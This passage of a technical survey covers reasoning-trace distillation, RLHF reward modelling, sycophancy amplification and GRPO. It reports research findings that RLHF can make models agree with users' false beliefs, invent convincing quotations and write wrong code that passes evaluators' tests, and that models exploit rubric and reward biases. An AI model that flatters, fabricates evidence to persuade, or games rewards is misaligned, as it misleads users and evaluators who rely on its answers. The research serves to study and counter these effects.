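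These results are compatible with the damage from deleting steps, because Li and colleagues removed steps throughout the trace, leaving many breaks in the argument, whereas Hwang and colleagues left only one. The effect of deleting steps also depends on the teacher's style. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 10 to 30 percent of steps harmed students of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, much more than it harmed students of DeepSeek-R1. Deleting 20 percent of R1's steps even raised one benchmark score by 5 percent in relative terms, which suggests that R1's traces contain a lot of repetition.

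Order matters less when a model reads a finished trace. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that reordering the lines of a trace barely affected a model's ability to extract the answer. With all the prose removed and the lines in arbitrary order, accuracy was still 83 percent, although the model needed the numbers and the stated answer. Learning to write from shuffled traces is harder because a model writing a trace can use only what it has written so far, while a model reading one can use a result from anywhere in it.

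### Choosing a teacher

In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the strongest available model is the best teacher. They had 11 teachers write traces for the same 5,000 mathematics problems, then trained five base models as students on each teacher's traces. The table shows five of the teachers and three of the students, with scores averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

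| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 52.0 | 26.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than QwQ-32B on the benchmarks, but students trained on its examples did much worse than those trained on QwQ-32B's. A 4-billion-parameter teacher worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1 or better for all three students shown. Four of the five students in the full experiment were Qwen models, which might favor Qwen teachers, but the Llama student also learned well from Qwen teachers.

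The researchers looked for a measure that would predict a good match before training. One candidate is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives a token. Another is rank, the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens, where 1 is the most likely. Their rank-surprisal ratio combines the two over a whole trace:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \text{rank}(y_t)}{\sum_t -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

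A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it. One with a probability of 0.001 and rank 200 has a ratio of 29 and is far from what the student would generate. A token with a probability of 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.87. It is unlikely enough to teach the student something, but the student already ranks it near the top.

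Across the five students, the ratio's rank correlation with results after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value, where 1 would mean that it ordered the teachers perfectly. Surprisal alone was less reliable. For example, the Qwen2.5-7B student found traces from Magistral-Small less surprising than those from Qwen3-8B, but performed worse after training on them.

In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a simple loss can help choose a teacher. They asked each candidate teacher to rephrase a set of problems, and the teachers whose rephrasings had the lowest loss under the student trained it best. This test may work because it scores only the restated problem, so it can favor familiar wording without also favoring solutions the student could already write.

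Work on agents gives a clearer example of a strong model being a poor teacher. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained student models on solutions from four teacher models, using about 8,100 command-line tasks that all four had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4 percent on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its 32-billion-parameter student scored 15.5 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3 percent, but its student scored 20.6 percent.

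DeepSeek took more turns per task than Claude, 7.3 compared with 3.8, and more often inspected a file or folder before acting on it. When researchers left those inspections out of the training loss, the student's score fell from 20.6 to 17.2 percent. Leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen turns lowered it only to 19.1 percent. Length alone did not explain DeepSeek's advantage as a teacher, since its longest successful attempts trained a slightly worse student than its shortest. Claude may have inferred what the files contained without looking, which a weaker student can't learn to do by copying its commands.

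A weaker teacher does not always produce a better student, though. In Lù and Reddy's experiment, Gemini 3 Flash solved far fewer web tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and the student trained on Flash's trajectories did worse than the one trained on Pro's, even though it had more examples.

### Difficulty, student capacity and quantity

The best examples also depend on the student model. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) used two teacher models to answer 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they selected either the response to which the student assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. After one pass through the data, students of every size generally did better with the likely responses. After five passes, the three smallest students, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, still did better with likely responses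 on most benchmarks. But the 8-billion-parameter student did better with unlikely responses on nine of ten benchmarks, and the 7-billion-parameter student did so on six.

The smallest student often responded to unfamiliar examples by repeating the question or a wrong answer. But the students differed in Qwen generation as well as size, and one had extra mathematical training. The reported scores are also the best of up to 20 checkpoints, so they overstate what a developer could expect from a checkpoint chosen in advance.

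Yang, Tao and colleagues found a similar dependence on size when they trained students on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1 percent, slightly more than after training on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 3.5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent after training on DeepSeek's successes. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) proposes rewriting traces for small students, since they may be unable to learn from a teacher's abandoned attempts.

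Developers often prefer difficult problems, but rating their difficulty can be slow. Jin and colleagues estimate difficulty from the first 100 tokens of a teacher's trace, which usually restate the problem. They slightly perturb the student's weights and measure its loss on those tokens; this loss tends to be higher for harder problems. They discard the easier group, sample problems with varied loss patterns, and only then generate full traces. With 5,000 examples chosen this way, a student matched one trained on 89,000 examples from an established data set, and with 7,500 it did 2.5 percent better.

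Other experiments also show diminishing returns from adding training examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, 16,000 R1 examples raised average accuracy from 54.2 to 69.4 percent, and further examples, up to 64,000, brought smaller gains. Lù and Reddy's web agent scored 37.0 percent when trained on 715 trajectories, 40.2 percent on 1,430 and 41.5 percent on 2,322.

A few thousand examples may be enough because the student model can already solve many of the problems in some of its attempts. Li and colleagues found that one response from a fine-tuned student was about as accurate as the best of 2 to 16 responses from the same model before training. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10 percent of one benchmark's problems even with eight attempts at each, improved only marginally.

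Researchers disagree about how difficulty interacts with length. Yu and colleagues cite one study that found length to matter more than difficulty, and another in which accuracy fell when reasoning traces were either too short or too long. They warn that many such findings are correlational, because a longer trace usually also differs in structure and may come from a harder problem or a different teacher model.

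### Losing the trace

Fine-tuning can also remove reasoning traces. The Allen Institute did this deliberately with Olmo 3 Instruct, but it can happen by accident when someone adapts a reasoning model using ordinary questions and answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate traces.

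Reasoning models usually mark the start and end of a trace with tags. When the training data has no traces, a developer can either include an empty pair of tags or omit the tags. In both cases the model can lower its loss by going straight to the answer.

Twist and colleagues count a trace as valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. A valid trace may still be incorrect or unfaithful. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B wrote no valid traces on chemistry questions, whether the training data had empty tags or no tags, while their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 percent. Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces for 71 percent of the questions after training with empty tags, but for none after training without tags. Olmo-3-7B kept about 60 percent of its traces, and most of its failures were traces it began but didn't finish.

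The loss sometimes spread to other subjects. With empty tags in the chemistry data, Qwen3-8B wrote valid traces for only 60 percent of grade-school mathematics problems. It answered 98 percent of those correctly but only 80 percent of all the problems. The accuracy $a$ of its other responses must then satisfy

$$0.60 \times 98 + 0.40 \times a \approx 80$$

which gives about 53 percent. The problems in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so restoring every trace would not necessarily bring the total to 98 percent.

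One remedy is to leave the empty trace out of the loss, so that the model isn't trained to write one. For Llama-R1-8B with empty tags, this did not help on chemistry, where 62 percent of traces were valid, but it improved mathematics traces compared with training without tags. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini brought the model close to 100 percent valid traces on every benchmark. The same GPT-5-mini traces made Olmo worse, with valid traces on only 22 percent of mathematics problems. Each result averages two training runs tested on 256 questions per benchmark, so small differences between remedies are uncertain. It is much clearer that two models stopped writing traces entirely, which testing only chemistry accuracy would not have revealed.

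### Traces that train well and traces that people can follow

Even when a model keeps its traces, the best ones for training may not be the easiest for people to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. Each question came with a passage containing the relevant facts. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with summaries of them, explanations written afterward, and short traces that a program built from the correct facts.

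R1's traces produced the most accurate student for three of the four models, while the program's traces were among the worst for training. The researchers then had a separate group of 25 people rate each type of trace. The program's traces were the easiest to follow overall. On a five-point scale for whether people could follow each step without confusion, they scored 4.84, compared with 3.46 for R1's traces. People also rated R1's traces as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 compared with 2.31.

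Bhambri and colleagues conclude that traces need not make sense to people to be useful for training, but their results support only the narrower claim that the easiest traces to read were not the most useful on this task. R1's traces were also much longer than the summaries, which were limited to 100 words, so the students may have benefited from the extra material or from learning to write more before answering. Most of the questions needed only one or two facts, and different traces might work better on a harder task.

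A trace can be hard to follow and still contain information that the model uses. Li and colleagues found that replacing every digit or shuffling the steps did a great deal of harm, when either change should have done little if traces were meaningless filler. But their results do not show that a student's own trace is faithful. Bhambri and colleagues' questionnaire had a category called faithfulness, but it covered whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the passage. A trace could score well on both and still leave out what produced the answer.

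## Annotator preferences and the rewards learned from them

Bhambri and colleagues had people rate reasoning traces, but those ratings did not influence any model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), such judgments determine the reward. If annotators favor long, confident or agreeable responses even when the responses are wrong, training can strengthen those qualities too.

### What annotators do and who they are

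An annotator's basic task is to read a prompt and pick the better of two responses shown side by side. Other tasks involve grading. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter named Fowler describes scoring a chatbot's conversations from 1 to 5 and typing a justification for each score. A document known as the "bible" set out how the chatbot should respond, so the scores depended on the client's instructions as well as Fowler's judgment.

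Time limits also affect ratings. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for a contractor that rated Google's Bard chatbot, said raters could get two minutes for a response that would take 15 to verify (Fortune, 2023). An annotator with so little time has to rely largely on how convincing the response sounds.

Many annotators are now specialists. Google's "super rater" program required a master's degree or a PhD, according to a Wired report summarized by Slashdot. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies. One of these platforms, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on it each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some specialists write rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score responses. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make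 $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares this work to designing the bar exam.

Annotators' preferences may be less firm than their recorded choices suggest. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected response as the chosen one when asking for the explanation. People did not report the swap on 91 percent of these trials. One person who had chosen a sensible account of why Lucifer is known as the morning star praised the rejected response after the swap as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

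The explanation page showed only one response, so some people may have forgotten which one they had picked. The experiment suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that an annotator chose for a good reason, though it doesn't show that the original choices were wrong.

### From choices to a reward

To train a reward model on annotators' choices, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

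$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for the prompt $x$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

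Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer the long response over the terse one for the pencil problem. The formula fits these choices if the long response's reward is one unit higher, because $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. If 88 of 100 preferred it, the gap would be about two units. The formula uses only the gap, so adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preferences.

The choices do not record why annotators preferred the long response. They may have valued the check at the end, or they may have assumed that a longer response was more careful. In either case, a reward model can predict the choices from length, so it may give high scores to long responses that contain no check.

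Wu's tests show that a poor reward model can be hard to notice. Wu trained reward models on a public preference data set after swapping the chosen and rejected labels in some pairs. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. For the small model, the gap fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong, and for a larger model, when about 33 percent were.

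With half the labels swapped, the data contained no information about which response people preferred. The small model's rewards had a correlation of 0.39 with response length, compared with 0.16 under the original labels. This suggests that reward models can rely on length when the labels are unreliable. Wu says that such a model orders responses by length, though a correlation of 0.39 is too weak for a strict ordering.

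### From a reward to a policy

The developer then optimizes the policy against the reward model, using the objective with a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$. If we write $\eta = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization, the policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}\right]$$

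Writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ shows why. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence has its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The formula multiplies the probability of each response by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the formula to study sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a user's false belief.

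Suppose 30 percent of the starting policy's responses to a question agree with the user's mistake and 70 percent correct it. Suppose also that agreement earns one extra unit of reward, and that the responses do not otherwise differ in reward. The share that agrees after optimization is then

$$\frac{0.3\, e^{\eta}}{0.3\, e^{\eta} + 0.7}$$

The policy agrees about 54 percent of the time at an optimization strength of 1, 76 percent at 2 and 96 percent at 4. A one-unit reward advantage for agreement corresponds to 73 percent of annotators preferring it, so strong optimization can make the policy far more one-sided than the annotators.

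Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem gives the change for any measurable property of a response. If $g$ is 1 for responses that have the property and 0 for the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\eta r}\right)}{Z} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that have the property, $m_1$ is their average weight $e^{\eta r}$, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. In the example at a strength of 1, the numerator is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (2.72 - 1)$, or 0.36, and $Z$ is 1.52. The change is 0.24, so agreement rises from 30 to 54 percent.

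The factor $p(1-p)$ means that optimization has less effect on a property that is very rare. If the starting policy agreed with the mistake only 1 percent of the time, an optimization strength of 1 would raise this to 2.7 percent, but a strength of 4 would raise it to 36 percent. A good starting policy therefore offers limited protection against heavy optimization.

Weak optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing responses earn more on average than corrections, and less common if they earn less. Strong optimization gives more influence to a few very high rewards. For example, if every correction earns 1 unit, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and the tenth earns 5, agreement earns less on average. At an optimization strength of 0.1, it becomes slightly less common. At a strength of 1, it rises from 30 to 71 percent because the rare reward of 5 has so much weight.

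Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. The reward can therefore favor agreement on average even if most annotators do not prefer it in most comparisons, and it can favor correction even if they do. For example, if annotators prefer agreement with a probability of 55 percent in nine comparisons and 1 percent in a tenth, the average log-odds are negative and the reward favors correction on average.

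### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

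They then tested whether this gap predicted behavior, using best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Increasing $N$ made the selected response more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement had earned more reward than correction, and less likely to on prompts where correction had earned more.

The researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree when they measured the rewards, so those responses may differ from what a policy would write unprompted. The best-of-$N$ results lessen this concern, since the measured gap predicted the direction of change for responses that another model wrote without being told which side to take. Another limitation is that the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization.

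Annotators may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. They cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that responses matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness.

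A chatbot can also become sycophantic in public use. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

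### Explanations that persuade

The covariance theorem applies equally to length, confidence and the persuasiveness of an explanation. Persuasiveness matters most for reasoning, because annotators often use an explanation to decide whether an answer is right. If they can't check the explanation, RLHF may reward the model for making wrong answers look well reasoned.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early test of this idea. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions from QuALITY about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B worked on programming problems from APPS.

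For QuALITY, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted as correct.

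| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | False positives before RLHF, % | False positives after RLHF, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Evaluators approved more responses after RLHF, although the models' accuracy barely changed. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the first reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they did not seem to be trying less hard.

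The models' wrong responses had become harder to recognize. On QuALITY, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics and was less likely to contradict itself within an argument. On APPS, its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

### The dispute over the evidence

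Later work often cites the study as evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, uses it to argue that a flawed reward can move a policy abruptly toward a persuasive style. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*.

During RLHF on QuALITY, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check the argument against the story. The policy saw only a short opening section of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. On APPS, the training code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged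 dense programs that were hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran the QuALITY experiment that used general preferences. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they again withheld the text missing from the original experiment but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement required the full passage. Even in that run, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result also depended on the older model or other details of the setup.

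The original study's first author replied that the missing context was intentional, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues respond that those judges had other help checking arguments, and that the original paper never mentioned the restriction. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three settings. They accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems that learned from user feedback.

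Despite this criticism, the models that Wen and colleagues trained did become more convincing to human evaluators without becoming more accurate. But the study can't show how often this happens under ordinary RLHF, where a developer would normally give the policy the text it needs to answer.

The rerun also showed a clear case of unfaithful explanation. With the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question, and then wrote an argument for it. The argument referred to the story, but the story had almost no influence on the choice. A reward model that scored only how plausible the argument sounded would not penalize this.

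### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

If a developer knows that a reward favors agreement, one solution is to subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs at its starting level:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example, a one-unit penalty cancels the bonus for agreement and returns the rate to 30 percent. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

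Penalizing one property can also change others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model with length penalties of different sizes. The table compares results with no penalty and with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
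| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Share of TriviaQA questions answered correctly | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. RLHF without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the decline.

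A likely reason is that cautious wording takes space. When length is penalized, the policy can shorten its responses by dropping qualifications, and reward models already tend to score confident responses higher. Having less room to work out an answer might also reduce accuracy, so the rise in confidence is the clearest sign that optimization pressure had shifted from length to confidence.

Developers may miss such a shift if they test the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. One common correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in that set and subtracts the estimated contribution. A test on the same set will then find no dependence on length because the correction has removed it. But the optimized policy writes different responses, in which length may relate to reward differently.

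Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in a published correction. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the prompts. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models favored shorter responses after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favored longer responses before it.

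They also proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The same reward model can have different effects on different starting policies, and testers can't tell from a fixed set which effect will occur. They recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the responses that policy produces. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough of this evidence to show that a bias had gone.

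### Biases that annotators share

Collecting more labels won't necessarily remove a bias. It reduces errors that vary at random between annotators, but not errors that many annotators make in the same direction.

Suppose unhurried annotators prefer a correction to an agreeable mistake 60 percent of the time, and hurried annotators do so 40 percent of the time. If three quarters of the labels come from hurried annotators, 45 percent of all labels will favor the correction. The developer may not notice from 100 labels that the reward favors the mistake. Collecting 100,000 labels will bring the estimate close to 45 percent, and the reward model will learn the preference for the mistake more reliably.

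Checks of agreement between annotators may even make such data look good. If 90 percent of annotators independently prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, two of them will make the same choice 82 percent of the time. A developer who discards pairs on which two annotators disagree would usually keep this pair.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress and distressing material could create a shared bias of this kind, perhaps by making annotators favor emotionally validating responses. The paper proposes ways to test the idea but does not measure the effect. Testing it properly would require records that outsiders rarely have, such as which tasks an annotator did before making a choice and how long they had been working.

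### Rubrics as a form of annotation

With rubrics, experts state their preferences in advance. According to 凤凰网, companies could train programming models by checking whether code ran, but they had no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. They have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria for good work in these fields. For one project, a worker spent several hours per task writing a realistic question, an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

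*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical way to turn such a list into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for a desirable quality and negative for an undesirable one. A language model acting as judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the response meets the criterion's description and 0 if it does not:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

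A rubric for legal advice might assign a weight of 5 to stating the right rule, 3 to mentioning an exception and −2 to inventing a case. A response that states the rule, omits the exception and invents nothing scores $(5 + 0 + 2)/10$, or 0.7. One that covers both points but invents a case scores higher, at 0.8. An expert who considers an invented case unacceptable would need to give it a larger negative weight, because the policy will learn the preferences in the formula even if the expert did not intend them.

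A detailed score can help training even when experts have little time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), experts graded a small sample of rewritten search queries, and the researchers turned their judgments into a rubric for a language model to apply. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the responses to it receive the same score. A graded rubric can give different scores to responses that a cruder measure would score the same, and adding it improved the results on the one data set the researchers tested.

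Style still influences rewards when responses are graded with rubrics. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training on about 320 prompts with an average of about seven expert-approved criteria each. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the judge can also introduce biases, such as favoring long or flattering responses.

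The choice of judge alone can affect what a model learns. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model with each of five judges and got substantially different scores on medical and scientific questions. Simply averaging the judges did not beat the best single one, but they got better results than with any single judge by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges disagreed. Like an agreement check on human annotators, this method can't remove a bias that all the judges share.

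Some rubrics come from language models instead of experts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models propose criteria and then merges their proposals. This is cheaper, but the criteria reflect the models' standards of quality, which earlier preference training may have shaped.

### Why developers still use preferences

A program can check whether an answer gives the right number of pencil packs, but it can't decide whether an explanation suits a frightened patient or whether a short story has a good ending. Someone has to judge such responses, and choosing the better of two is often easier than listing everything that makes it better. An annotator comparing whole responses can also take into account qualities that a rubric's author forgot to include.

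Comparisons can also help produce rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write criteria for a prompt and another to use them to choose between two responses. Both models earn a reward when the choice matches the annotator's, so the annotators' preferences determine which criteria the first model learns to write.

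The experiments on biased rewards also offer some support for using preferences. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favored correction over agreement on most of their prompts, even though every prompt contained a user's mistake. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, a reward model trained on general human preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points without checking answers against the correct choice, but only when it had the passage. This suggests that giving annotators and reward models the information they need may matter as much as correcting their biases afterward.

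## Rewards for correct final answers

A program can check an answer to the pencil problem by comparing the model's last number with 13, so the reward doesn't depend on whether an annotator finds the explanation convincing. But a reward of 1 or 0 contains no information about the explanation, and the only way to learn which parts of a response helped is to compare many attempts.

### One GRPO update

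Most experiments on verifiable rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO replaces this prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

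Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the pencil problem, of which two end in 13 and six in 12. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how well a response did compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it had any bearing on the answer. For a group of $G$ responses, the algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase

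$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. Training can increase the total by making tokens in correct responses more likely and tokens in wrong responses less likely. The clip limits how much a single update can gain from each token. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct response began with a probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the total any further.

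SFT raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to 1 minus its probability. At the start of an update, GRPO applies almost the same rule to tokens the model wrote itself, but multiplies the change by the advantage and divides it by the length of the response. If "Wait" had a probability of 0.10 at some point in a correct response with an advantage of 1.73, its score there rises in proportion to 1.73 × 0.90. In a wrong response of the same length with an advantage of −0.58, it falls in proportion to 0.58 × 0.90. Individual changes are small. Raising the score by 0.1 would move the probability only from 0.10 to 0.109, but a training run makes hundreds of updates.

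If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean (1 or 0), so the differences from the mean are zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) include a tiny constant to keep the division stable. Every advantage is then zero, and the group provides no learning signal, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

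If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is mixed with probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this is 99 percent for a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 8 percent for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. With 64 responses, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the probability for the harder problem rises to 47 percent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier algorithms, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group.

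### How a reward for answers can teach checking

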